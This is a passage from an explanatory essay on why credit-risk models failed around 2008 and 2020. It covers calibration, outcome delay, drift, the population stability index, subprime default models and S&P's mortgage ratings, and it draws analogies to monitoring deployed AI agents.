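# What Credit Model Performance in the 2008 and 2020 Shocks Teaches About Monitoring Deployed AI

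## How credit models are built and monitored

A credit model is a statistical formula that uses facts about a borrower to estimate how likely they are to default, or fail to repay as agreed. Lenders often count a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days or more past due. Banks use these models to approve loans, set interest rates, set aside money for losses and calculate how much capital they need. Rating agencies and regulators apply similar models to pools of mortgages and to whole institutions. Many such models were being used to make decisions when American house prices fell and credit markets seized up in 2007 and 2008, and again when the pandemic shut economies in 2020. A good number of these models went wrong, and investigators, supervisors and researchers later documented how.

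That record matters to more people now because companies deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. Their operators have to notice when an agent's behaviour changes after release. Banks have long had a similar problem with credit models. In both cases, the system is built on past data, conditions change, and evidence of a fault arrives late or never.

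### From past loans to a cut-off

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps in building a credit model. The developer starts with loans old enough to show whether the borrower defaulted, and records each borrower's characteristics at the time of the original decision along with the later outcome. The developer sorts each characteristic into ranges, such as income brackets, and gives each range a weight based on the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters that fall in it. The developer removes characteristics that predict little or that the law forbids using. The last step is usually a logistic regression.

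Logistic regression works with odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the borrower's characteristics. Fitting means choosing the constant a and the coefficients b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Each coefficient then multiplies the odds. In *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis* (2025), Lee and Lee fitted a monthly version to loans from Freddie Mac, one of the two big government-sponsored American mortgage companies. Their coefficient on the ratio of debt payments to income was 0.0432 per percentage point, so ten more points multiply the monthly odds of default by about 1.54. They also included the unemployment rate, and there one extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.30. A conventional approval model has no such term. It contains only what the lender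 knew on the day of the loan.

A credit score is usually the same quantity on a scale that is easier to read. The lender chooses how many points double the odds, perhaps 20, and adds a constant to put the scores in a convenient range. It then sets a cut-off score, below which it refuses credit, by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the extra bad accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an American bank supervisor, described this process to its examiners in *Scoring and Modeling* (March 2007). It wrote that a development sample normally has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

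### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases from safe to risky, and calibration is how closely its predicted rates match the actual rates. The two are largely independent. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), written by experts from supervisors and central banks in eleven countries, treats them as separate stages of validation and describes the methods for calibration as much less mature than those for discrimination.

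Suppose a lender sorts its borrowers into five score bands, and then the odds of default double in every band.

| Score band | Share of borrowers | Predicted default rate | Actual rate after the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 1% | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | 6.5% | 11.8% |

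The bands are still in the same order. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Here it falls from 0.720 to 0.718, a change too small to notice on a chart, even though the lender gets 1,176 defaults per 10,000 loans instead of the expected 650.

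The cut-off fails along with the predicted default rates. If the lender refuses band 1 to hold defaults at 5%, its approved borrowers now default at 9.4%, and refusing band 2 as well lowers that only to 6.8%. On a scale where every 20 points doubles the odds, scores are now 20 points too high, so someone who scores 700 performs as someone who scored 680 used to. The lender can easily correct this by adding ln 2 to the constant a, but it needs outcomes to know that it should.

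*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real loans. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and applied them to its 2016 loans. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models were mediocre at ranking loans by risk, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.66, but they did slightly better on the 2016 loans than on held-out loans from 2013. Their predicted default rates for the 2016 loans missed the actual rates by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting only the constant in each model removed 64 to 93% of that error. The researchers chose the shift using the 2016 outcomes, though, so no lender could have made the same correction in 2016.

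Lenders check a model's calibration with a backtest, which compares its past predictions with what then happened. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender has 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5% and waits a year to see whether about five of them default. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of 2.2 defaults here, so eight defaults would be only weak evidence that the model is wrong. With 10,000 customers, the lender expects 500 defaults with a standard deviation of 22, so 700 defaults would be strong evidence against the model if borrowers defaulted independently of one another.

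Borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once. Suppose a lender has n borrowers, each with default probability p. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the variance of the number of defaults is n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 10,000 borrowers and a default probability of 5%, the expected number of defaults is 500. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 22 to about 219, so 700 defaults would be an ordinary bad year. The Basel Committee's experts saw no clean solution, because tests that assume independence reject well-behaved models, while tests that allow for correlation catch only the obvious failures.

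### Waiting for outcomes

Outcome delay is the time between a model's decision and the result that shows whether it was right. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for credit unions and other small British lenders, puts the usual delay for approval models at 12 to 18 months. In its example monitoring chart, the newest point is for borrowers scored in March 2022, which the lender could not plot until March 2023. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval a blind period. Developers also have to wait for outcomes before they can build a model, and the FDIC remarked that scorecards could therefore be considered antiquated by the time lenders put them into production.

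Lenders monitor loans partly by vintage, meaning all the loans made in the same period, so that they can compare loans of the same age. An overall default rate mixes ages, and at a fast-growing lender most loans are too young to have gone bad, which makes the overall rate look better. Lee and Lee followed mortgages for up to 36 months and counted a loan as bad if it fell 60 days or more behind. They found that 5.1% of the 2018 vintage went bad, 5.7% of 2019, 2.7% of 2020 and 2.6% of 2021. The pooled rate of 3.8% doesn't match the rate for any of the four vintages. All of the 2018 and 2019 loans were made before the pandemic, which probably explains a large part of the difference, though the kind of people taking out mortgages may also have changed.

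The other remedy is to look at early delinquency. Fair4All Finance suggests counting borrowers who fall two payments behind within six months, as a stand-in for default within twelve. That halves the wait but can't remove it, because even a borrower who never makes a monthly payment takes about four months to become 90 days late. Lenders also estimate the link between early arrears and eventual default from past loans, so it may not hold in the shock they are trying to detect.

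Young vintages can also be misleading. The public LendingClub file that Shoeibi and colleagues used contains only loans whose final status was known when the data were extracted. If the file left out 2016 loans that were still being repaid but kept those that had already defaulted, the 2016 vintage would look worse than it was. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise from 15.6% to 23.3% came from this exclusion and how much from riskier borrowers.

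### The applicants nobody observes

A lender sees how accepted applicants repay but never learns how rejected applicants would have repaid. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), the model is therefore built on a sample that differs from the people it will score, and testing it on accepted loans overstates how well it will do on all applicants.

Manual decisions make this worse. If staff turn down anyone with a court judgment for debt, whatever their score, and the model has no field for court judgments, accepted borrowers at a given score are safer than applicants overall at that score. If staff later stop applying the rule, defaults will rise at every score even though the applicants haven't changed.

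Lenders commonly use reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have performed and adding the guesses to the data. The alternative is to lend to some of them, which costs money. Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare data set from a lender that had approved some loans at random. In that data, reject inference improved models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation of the model helped more, and using the corrected evaluation to choose acceptance rates raised profit by about 8%. This matters for monitoring because a lender that lowers its cut-off accepts applicants of a kind for which it has no outcomes of its own, so its past backtests provide very little evidence of how the model will perform on them.

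### Data drift and concept drift

After launch, a credit model can go wrong through data drift or concept drift. Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of borrower characteristics X that the model receives. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer demographics slowly change. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between those characteristics and the outcome Y. For example, an applicant with the same income, debts and payment record becomes more likely to default, perhaps because local employers have started laying people off.

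Writers use the terms "data drift" and "concept drift" loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which covers both kinds. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) contrasts a change in the underlying data with a change in the data's "statistical properties", but the two are hard to distinguish. The narrow definitions are worth keeping because the consequences differ. When only data drift occurs, a good model can stay accurate because its predictions change as the borrowers do. Under concept drift, the model is wrong about borrowers whose applications look familiar. Lenders can also detect data drift before loan outcomes come in, but they need those outcomes to detect concept drift.

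### The population stability index

This is why lenders lean on a measure that needs no outcomes. The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the current distribution of scores, or of any input, has moved from a reference distribution, usually the borrowers on whom the developer built the model. With rᵢ as the reference share in band i and cᵢ as the current share,

PSI = Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

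The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every band adds zero or more, and the total is zero only when the two distributions match. Here is the calculation for the five bands above, after some drift towards the riskier end.

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | 0.405 | 0.020 |
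| 2 | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | −0.03 | −0.163 | 0.005 |
| 5 (safest) | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.004 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.047 |

By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable, so 0.047 passes. A value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the index's name and these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the numbers in an example and did not tie them to a particular size of shift or sample.

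The significance of a PSI value depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of current borrowers times the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With five bands, that product exceeds 9.5 by chance only one time in twenty. A PSI of 0.047 is therefore unremarkable with 100 borrowers (4.7) but overwhelming evidence of some real shift with 10,000 (474). In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 borrowers and ten bands, the 0.25 rule called for a rebuild 24% of the time when nothing had changed. They also criticize the rule for almost never detecting a moderate shift with 500 borrowers. That criticism seems less fair, because the shift they simulated had a true PSI of 0.1, which calls only for a look under Lewis's scheme.

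In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) computed a weekly PSI for the number of credit enquiries, using a one-in-ten sample of applications to the consumer lender Home Credit. The index spiked in April 2020, early in the pandemic. Lending had collapsed, one week had only 82 applications, and the error band around the spike was too wide to support any conclusion. With ten bands and 82 applicants, chance alone would give an average PSI of about 0.11. From May the index was lower but stayed elevated, and its error band excluded zero, which showed that this drift was real. A team relying only on the PSI thresholds could easily have investigated the spike and missed the drift that followed.

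Even when PSI is measured well, a high value may not mean that borrowers are riskier or that the model ranks them less accurately. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that enters a market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Every file gains an enquiry, so the distribution of enquiries jumps even though nobody has become riskier. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that a model built on LendingClub's 2008 loans had a score PSI of 0.014 in 2009 and 0.759 by 2018, three times the level that signals a rebuild. This was a stress test, since no sensible lender would leave a model unchanged for a decade. The PSI measures how much the borrowers had changed, not whether the model still ranked them correctly. Shoeibi and colleagues found that ranking remained intact at the same lender between 2013 and 2016.

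In *Probability of Default*, Folpmers (2021) points out another gap in the formula, which has no term for how risky each band is. The default rates in the first table illustrate this.

| What happens | PSI | Default rate the model predicts | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Mix moves towards riskier bands, as above | 0.047 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Mix moves towards safer bands by the same amounts | 0.047 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
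| Mix unchanged, odds of default double in every band | 0 | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Riskier mix and doubled odds | 0.047 | 7.7% | 13.7% |

An index of 0.047 can accompany an 18% rise in expected defaults or a 12% fall, depending on which way the mix shifts. In the fourth row, the odds of default double but the mix is unchanged, so every ratio cᵢ / rᵢ is 1, every logarithm is zero and the PSI is zero, however many borrowers stop paying. Doubling the default rates instead of the odds would bring the total to 13%, with the PSI still at zero. The PSI alone can't measure erosion in a model's predictive power, though the FDIC told its examiners that it helps to do so.

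Solozobov ran a version of the fourth row on 590,540 online card transactions. He left the inputs unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate had dropped from 3.6% to 0.2%. All his monitors that don't use outcomes, including PSI, gave the same readings as on the original data. This result was guaranteed, since the same inputs to the same model produce the same scores. His opposite test is perhaps more instructive. When he added noise to three of the 52 inputs, the monitor of input drift reached its worst possible reading in the first month, but the model's F1 score (a combined measure of how many frauds it catches and how many of its alarms are correct) barely changed, at 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

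In March 2007 the FDIC was also warning examiners that models built during strong growth might be ill-prepared for a recession. Lenders were about to find out. Seven cases from finance follow, starting with the subprime mortgage models of that period, and three questions apply to each of them:

- What changed: the mix of cases, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or only the way someone recorded them?
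- Which measure moved first, and how long before the losses?
- Who acted on it?

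## Subprime default models, 1997 to 2007

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Lenders securitize these loans by pooling them and selling investors claims on the pool's payments. According to trade figures cited in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), the securitized share of new subprime loans in the United States rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors valued the pools using default models based on recorded facts about each borrower. These models badly underestimated defaults on loans made in 2005 and 2006, partly, it seems, because selling loans changed how lenders chose borrowers.

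### What lenders stopped finding out

Rajan and colleagues divide a lender's knowledge into hard and soft information. Hard information is anything an outsider can check, such as a credit score or a tax return. Soft information is anything an outsider can't, such as a loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose her job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Gathering it takes staff time. In their theory, selling loans removes the reason to gather it:

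1. A lender that keeps its loans bears the losses. It pays for soft information whenever the hard information leaves real doubt, and it refuses some applicants who look acceptable on paper.
2. The buyer of a loan sees only the hard information and the interest rate, so two loans that match on those fetch the same price.
3. A lender that expects to sell can therefore pass on a loan it knows to be bad at the price of a good one. It gains nothing by refusing the applicant, so it has no reason to pay to find out.
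4. Investors in the theory understand this and pay less for every such loan. That doesn't bring the screening back, because a lender can't prove that it screened.
5. People whom a loan officer would once have refused now get loans, and on paper they look the same as the safer borrowers in the old data.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical scores, loans and paperwork, but 800 have a 10% chance of defaulting and 200 have a 50% chance. If interviews let the lender spot and refuse 150 of the riskier 200, it makes 850 loans and about 105 default, a rate of 12.4%. If the lender then stops interviewing, it makes all 1,000 loans and about 180 default, a rate of 18%. The default rate has changed for applicants with the same recorded data, which is concept drift. A model fitted on the earlier loans still predicts 12.4%, and the population stability index (PSI) stays at zero, because the recorded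 data are the same as before.

Rajan and colleagues call this a Lucas critique, after an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. A relation fitted to past data partly reflects how people chose to behave under the conditions at the time. If conditions change and people respond, the relation changes too, however well it fitted before. In a mortgage model, the coefficient on the credit score reflects both the borrowers and the decisions of loan officers about which low-scoring borrowers to trust. Investors' reliance on such models added to the problem because lenders then knew which facts would affect the price of a loan.

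Outsiders cannot observe a lender's soft information, so Rajan and colleagues looked for evidence of it in interest rates. A lender that uses it will charge different rates to borrowers who look alike on paper. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a percentage of the home's value) accounted for only 3% of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997, but 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same credit score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores.

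The bunching counts against the rival explanation that cheap money from investors simply led lenders to take on riskier borrowers. In that case, interest rates at a given credit score should have spread out, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more. In the published version of the paper, Rajan and colleagues (2015) add that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

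### An old model on new loans

For their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on 267,511 loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders were securitizing about 35% of subprime loans. The inputs included the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of mortgage. Low-documentation loans, for which the borrower had given no proof of income, had their own coefficients. The researchers then used the model, without refitting it, to predict what share of each later year's loans would default within 24 months. The errors and actual rates below are from their January 2009 draft, and the other columns are calculated from them.

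| Loans made in | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Mean error (points) | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 | 4.3 |

The last row probably understates the failure, because the data end in May 2008, before many of the 2006 loans had been observed for the full 24 months.

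The early rows matter more for monitoring. The actual default rate fell by a quarter between the 2001 and 2003 loans, but the model predicted a fall of more than 40% because the average credit score had risen from 611 to 637 and interest rates had dropped. Most lenders would have taken the lower default rate as good news, even though the loans were performing worse than their recorded characteristics implied.

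The model also got worse at ranking, unlike the LendingClub models in the previous section. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well the predictions separate defaulters from other borrowers, fell from 7% on the loans used for fitting to about 3% on the 2001 loans and 1% on the 2006 loans. Adjusting the model's constant would have corrected the average prediction but not the ranking. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most according to the theory. Among the 2006 loans, a score one standard deviation (about 70 points) higher was associated with an error about a third smaller.

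A model can fail on later loans for many reasons, so Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on years when securitization was still low. They fitted a model on low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults for 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted 2000. The predictions missed the actual default rates of 11.0% and 11.9% by 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. The draft describes both errors as not significantly different from zero, which is a little surprising because, with some 18,000 and 25,000 loans, independent defaults would give a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Still, both errors are small compared with the later ones.

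They also compared loans by level of documentation. Full documentation records the borrower's income and assets, which leaves less for a loan officer to find out, so a model should stay more accurate on those loans. For this comparison, they refitted the models every year on all earlier loans.

| Loans made in | Error, low documentation (points) | Error, full documentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
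| 2001 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The two groups lived in much the same places. Of the zip codes with the most loans of each type, 82% were on both lists, so local house prices can't easily explain the gap. But the comparison assumes that people who wouldn't or couldn't prove their income were no more exposed to a downturn, and they may have been. The theory also has trouble explaining why the models were already underpredicting defaults in 2001 and 2002, when there was no gap.

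The remaining possible explanation is the fall in house prices. Rajan and colleagues gave the model they refitted each year each state's actual house price growth over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known.

| Loans made in | Error, frozen model | Error, refitted yearly | Error, refitted yearly and given future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
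| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Knowing future house prices still left about half of the refitted model's error, 59% for loans made in 2005 and 40% for those made in 2006. It made little difference for loans made from 2001 to 2004, and slightly increased the errors for 2002 and 2003. That makes sense because the national house price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

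Lost soft information probably does not explain all of the remaining half. The model's estimate of how house prices affect defaults came almost entirely from years when prices rose, so it may have understated the effect of a fall. According to the draft, falling prices and poor screening may also have made each other worse.

### How good times hid bad loans

Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, approached the question from a different direction. They asked how much worse each vintage performed than its recorded features and the economy could explain. In the December 2008 draft they used a random sample of one million subprime loans made from 2001 to 2007 and estimated

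ln(P / (1 − P)) = αₜ + β·x + Dₖ

Here P is the probability that a loan falls 60 days behind for the first time at age t months, and αₜ lets this risk vary with age. The x's are the recorded facts about the loan and borrower, plus changes in local house prices and state unemployment since the loan was made. Dₖ is a constant for each vintage k that measures how much better or worse that year's loans were than the rest of the equation implies.

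The table converts their estimates into odds. The second column compares each vintage with otherwise identical loans from 2001, and the other two columns give odds relative to average conditions over the whole period.

| Vintage | Adjusted odds of falling behind (2001 = 1) | Effect of house prices on the odds | Effect of mortgage rates on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.00 | +8% | +48% |
| 2002 | 1.05 | +5% | +18% |
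| 2003 | 1.27 | −10% | −5% |
| 2004 | 1.64 | −15% | −12% |
| 2005 | 1.78 | −2% | −8% |
| 2006 | 1.91 | +24% | +12% |
| 2007 | 1.95 | +39% | +15% |

Loan quality got worse six years in a row, although the last decline was too small to be statistically significant. On the log scale of the equation, about three quarters of the total decline had happened by 2004. In the unadjusted figures, however, the 2001 vintage had the third-highest delinquency rate of the seven and the 2003 vintage had the lowest.

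Rising house prices hide bad loans because a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell at a profit or refinance against the higher value of the house. The old loan is then paid off early and counts as a success.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert's estimates suggest that falling interest rates initially did more than house prices to mask the decline in loan quality, although the paper attributes the masking to house prices. The average rate on new subprime loans dropped from 9.7% in 2001 to 7.3% in 2004. By the paper's coefficients, this drop cut the odds of falling behind by about 41%, while the change in house-price growth cut them by about 21%. However, a mortgage rate partly reflects how risky the lender thought the borrower was, so not all of the 41% comes from lower payments.

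The decline in loan quality was visible before the crash. When Demyanyk and Van Hemert re-estimated their equation using only the data available at the end of 2005, each vintage from 2001 on was still worse than the one before. The 2006 and 2007 vintages also did worst among fixed-rate loans and among fully documented loans, so the decline wasn't confined to exotic mortgages.

Pooled delinquency figures could easily hide problems in newer loans. In August 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been fairly stable. That was true of all outstanding fixed-rate loans as a group. But fixed-rate loans had become a smaller share of new lending, so the average age of the pool was rising, which obscured the unusually poor performance of the loans made in 2006.

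Demyanyk and Van Hemert concluded in their 2011 paper that the firms that packaged the loans were aware of the decline in loan quality "to some extent". In early 2001, a borrower whose loan-to-value ratio was one standard deviation above average paid about 0.10 percentage points more in interest on the most common type of subprime mortgage. By late 2006 the premium was about 0.30 points, so the market was charging more for high loan-to-value ratios as they became riskier. Over the same period, however, the overall gap between subprime and ordinary mortgage rates narrowed. The rating agency Standard and Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007.

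### Whether the models or the forecasts were wrong

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen, 2008) has a different emphasis. As Rajan and colleagues summarize its argument, market participants could have worked out how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in house prices, but analysts' reports suggest that they thought such a fall unlikely. On this view, the main failure was in forecasting house prices, and people understood the relation between prices and foreclosures reasonably well. Taking the possibility of a fall in prices more seriously would then have helped more than better monitoring of the default model.

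The two accounts fit different years. A wrong forecast of house prices can't explain why a model underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, because prices kept rising for the two years after those loans were made. Gerardi and colleagues have a much stronger case for the 2006 loans, where knowing the path of prices removes 60% of the error that remained after refitting. Securitization also looks like a poor explanation for the final surge, because the securitized share of subprime loans was 76% in 2004 and 75% in 2006, by a trade count that Demyanyk and Van Hemert cite, while the frozen model's error more than tripled.

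In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used millions of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016 to both good and bad borrowers, including loans that lenders had kept. A logit fitted on 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37% for house purchases and 52% for refinancing. When they also gave the model actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, the shortfalls fell to 12% and 32%. This again suggests that the economy explains much of the shortfall but, at least for refinancing, not all of it.

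Kiefer and Mayock's models kept failing after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. A logit fitted on 2009 loans, with the same perfect foresight, overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. They conclude that loss of soft information through private securitization can't be the general explanation, and suggest that the link between recorded facts, borrowers' expectations and later economic events keeps changing.

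That is a fair objection to treating 2001 to 2006 as a special case, but it doesn't rule out the screening explanation for those years. Lenders also kept selling most of their mortgages after the crisis, mainly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or into other government-backed pools, so someone other than the lender still bore the risk on most loans.

Kiefer and Mayock repeated the exercise with random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, but these typically predicted worse than the logit. Fitting the logit on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made it more stable. This seems to conflict with the warning from Rajan and colleagues that a longer history mixes loans from different regimes and can make predictions worse. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of change. A long history helps if the future resembles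 some part of it, but no earlier period contained a market in which lenders sold most of their subprime loans.

### What a monitor could have seen by 2004

At the end of 2004, a risk team still using the model fitted on 1997 to 2000 loans would have had complete two-year outcomes for loans made in 2001 and 2002. Defaults were well above the prediction for both years: 16.0% against 12.0% for 2001 loans, and 14.1% against 9.4% for 2002 loans. The gap was growing while house prices rose, when a model fitted on earlier loans should, if anything, have predicted too many defaults. This made it harder to attribute the gap to the rise in unemployment after the 2001 recession or to chance, although the default rate can vary considerably by chance. If the correlation between borrowers' defaults is 0.01, the standard deviation of a year's default rate is about three points.

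The team could also have seen the change in pricing, which can be measured without waiting for loan outcomes. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 14% of the variation in interest rates in 2000 and 40% in 2004. On its own, this increase is ambiguous, because it could mean that lenders had got better at using scores. Together with a worsening backtest, it would have been a good reason to send someone to find out how lenders were approving loans. By contrast, a population stability index (PSI) on credit scores would have picked up a shift towards higher scores, which would have looked reassuring.

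The team could have used all of this to justify higher loss estimates for new loans. Rajan and colleagues recommend being extra conservative in this way while evidence about a new regime builds up. To predict that a third of the 2006 loans would default, the team would also have needed a view on house prices.

Refitting the model every year cut its error on 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, but assuming that these loans would default at the same rate as the 2005 loans would have given an error of only 12.1. The relation the model estimated was still changing, so each new fit was already out of date.

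Even that comparison overstates the benefit of refitting, because the test used outcomes that nobody had at the time. At the start of 2006, the newest loans with a full two-year record were those made in 2003, which had the lowest default rate in the series. A lender that refitted its model on complete outcomes would have added this low-default year to its data just as it began to make its worst loans.

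Refitting also made the trend harder to see. From 2001 to 2003, the frozen model's error rose from 4.0 to 4.7 to 5.0 points. With yearly refitting, the error on fully documented loans fell from 3.8 to 2.8 to 2.2 points, and the error on low-documentation loans stayed around 3. A team watching only the refitted models would have had little reason to worry until the results for 2004 loans came in, which is a good argument for keeping an old version running alongside the new one.

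## Standard and Poor's mortgage ratings, 2004 to 2007

Many investors in securitized mortgages relied on a rating agency to judge the loans. Standard and Poor's (S&P), one of the two biggest American agencies, had its own default model and a separate surveillance group that monitored deals after the initial rating. By early 2004, S&P's analysts had signs that the model understated risk, and by November 2006 the surveillance group could see that the newest deals were in trouble. S&P announced a mass review of its subprime ratings in July 2007.

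Details of how S&P worked internally are public largely because the American government sued. In 2015 S&P and its parent company, McGraw Hill Financial, paid $1.375 billion to settle with the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, both companies acknowledged the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Annex 1*. The rest of this section uses "agreed" only for facts in that statement. There was no trial, and McGraw Hill Financial (2015) stressed that the settlement contained no findings that it or S&P had broken the law. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, an official nevertheless said that the admitted facts made S&P's "unlawful role" clear, a conclusion S&P did not accept in the settlement.

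Most of the other evidence is sworn testimony from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), and some of it relies on a single witness.

### How the loan model produced a rating

A mortgage-bond rating is an opinion on how likely a bond is to pay its holders in full and on time. A bank that securitizes a pool of loans sells several classes of bonds backed by the pool. Borrowers' payments go to the top class first, so the bottom class takes the first losses. A class's credit enhancement, or protection, is the amount the pool can lose before that class loses anything. For example, if a class has $25 million of protection in a $500 million pool, the loans can lose 5% of their value before the class takes a loss. With enough protection, a bond backed by risky loans can be rated AAA, the top grade.

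Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, described how S&P rated mortgage securities in the *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). The bank sent S&P a file of a thousand to ten thousand loans or more, with at least 85 facts about each. S&P's loan model, LEVELS, estimated how each loan would perform, combined the results for the pool and calculated the protection against losses needed for every rating from AAA down to B. A committee then checked that staff had followed the steps, but did not vote on the result. Susan Barnes, who led the same business from 2005 to 2008, testified that the committee's judgement was an integral part of the process. By both accounts, S&P relied on others to verify the loan data.

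### The model built on 2.8 million loans

The 1996 version of LEVELS used data on about 250,000 loans, and the version introduced around the start of 2003 used about 650,000. Analysts collected data on 2.8 million loans for the next version, including the first sizeable sample of newer products such as loans with low initial payments. According to Raiter, early results in 2004 suggested that the model in use was underestimating the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, which ranked between subprime and prime and often required little proof of income. S&P adjusted the old model in March 2005 but, to Raiter's knowledge, never put the new one into use.

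Raiter left in April 2005, so he did not witness the later decisions, but he had more direct knowledge of the budget. He testified that management refused to fund the new model three years in a row without giving reasons, when his group rated more than 90% of the market and its revenue had grown tenfold in a decade.

This is only Raiter's account, but an internal email from March 2005 supports the main part of it. Frank Parisi, who had worked on the models, wrote that S&P could have released the new version months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A numbers "to preserve market share". He wrote that the first worrying results had come a year earlier, which matches Raiter's date of early 2004. Barnes, who received the email, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was Parisi's interpretation, though she agreed that market share was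 a factor people were considering.

The 2004 finding was limited to the lower classes. In the same email chain, staff thought that protection had to rise for subprime classes rated B and BB, and for Alt-A classes rated B, BB and BBB. The new data had therefore not shown that the AAA ratings were wrong.

Raiter believes that using the new model by early 2005 would have made the worst loans unprofitable to securitize. This might have happened, because a thicker cushion against losses makes a deal more expensive for the bank. But banks could have taken those deals to another agency, and even data on 2.8 million older loans could not fully show the risk of new loans that lenders had stopped screening properly.

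### Why old ratings kept their grades

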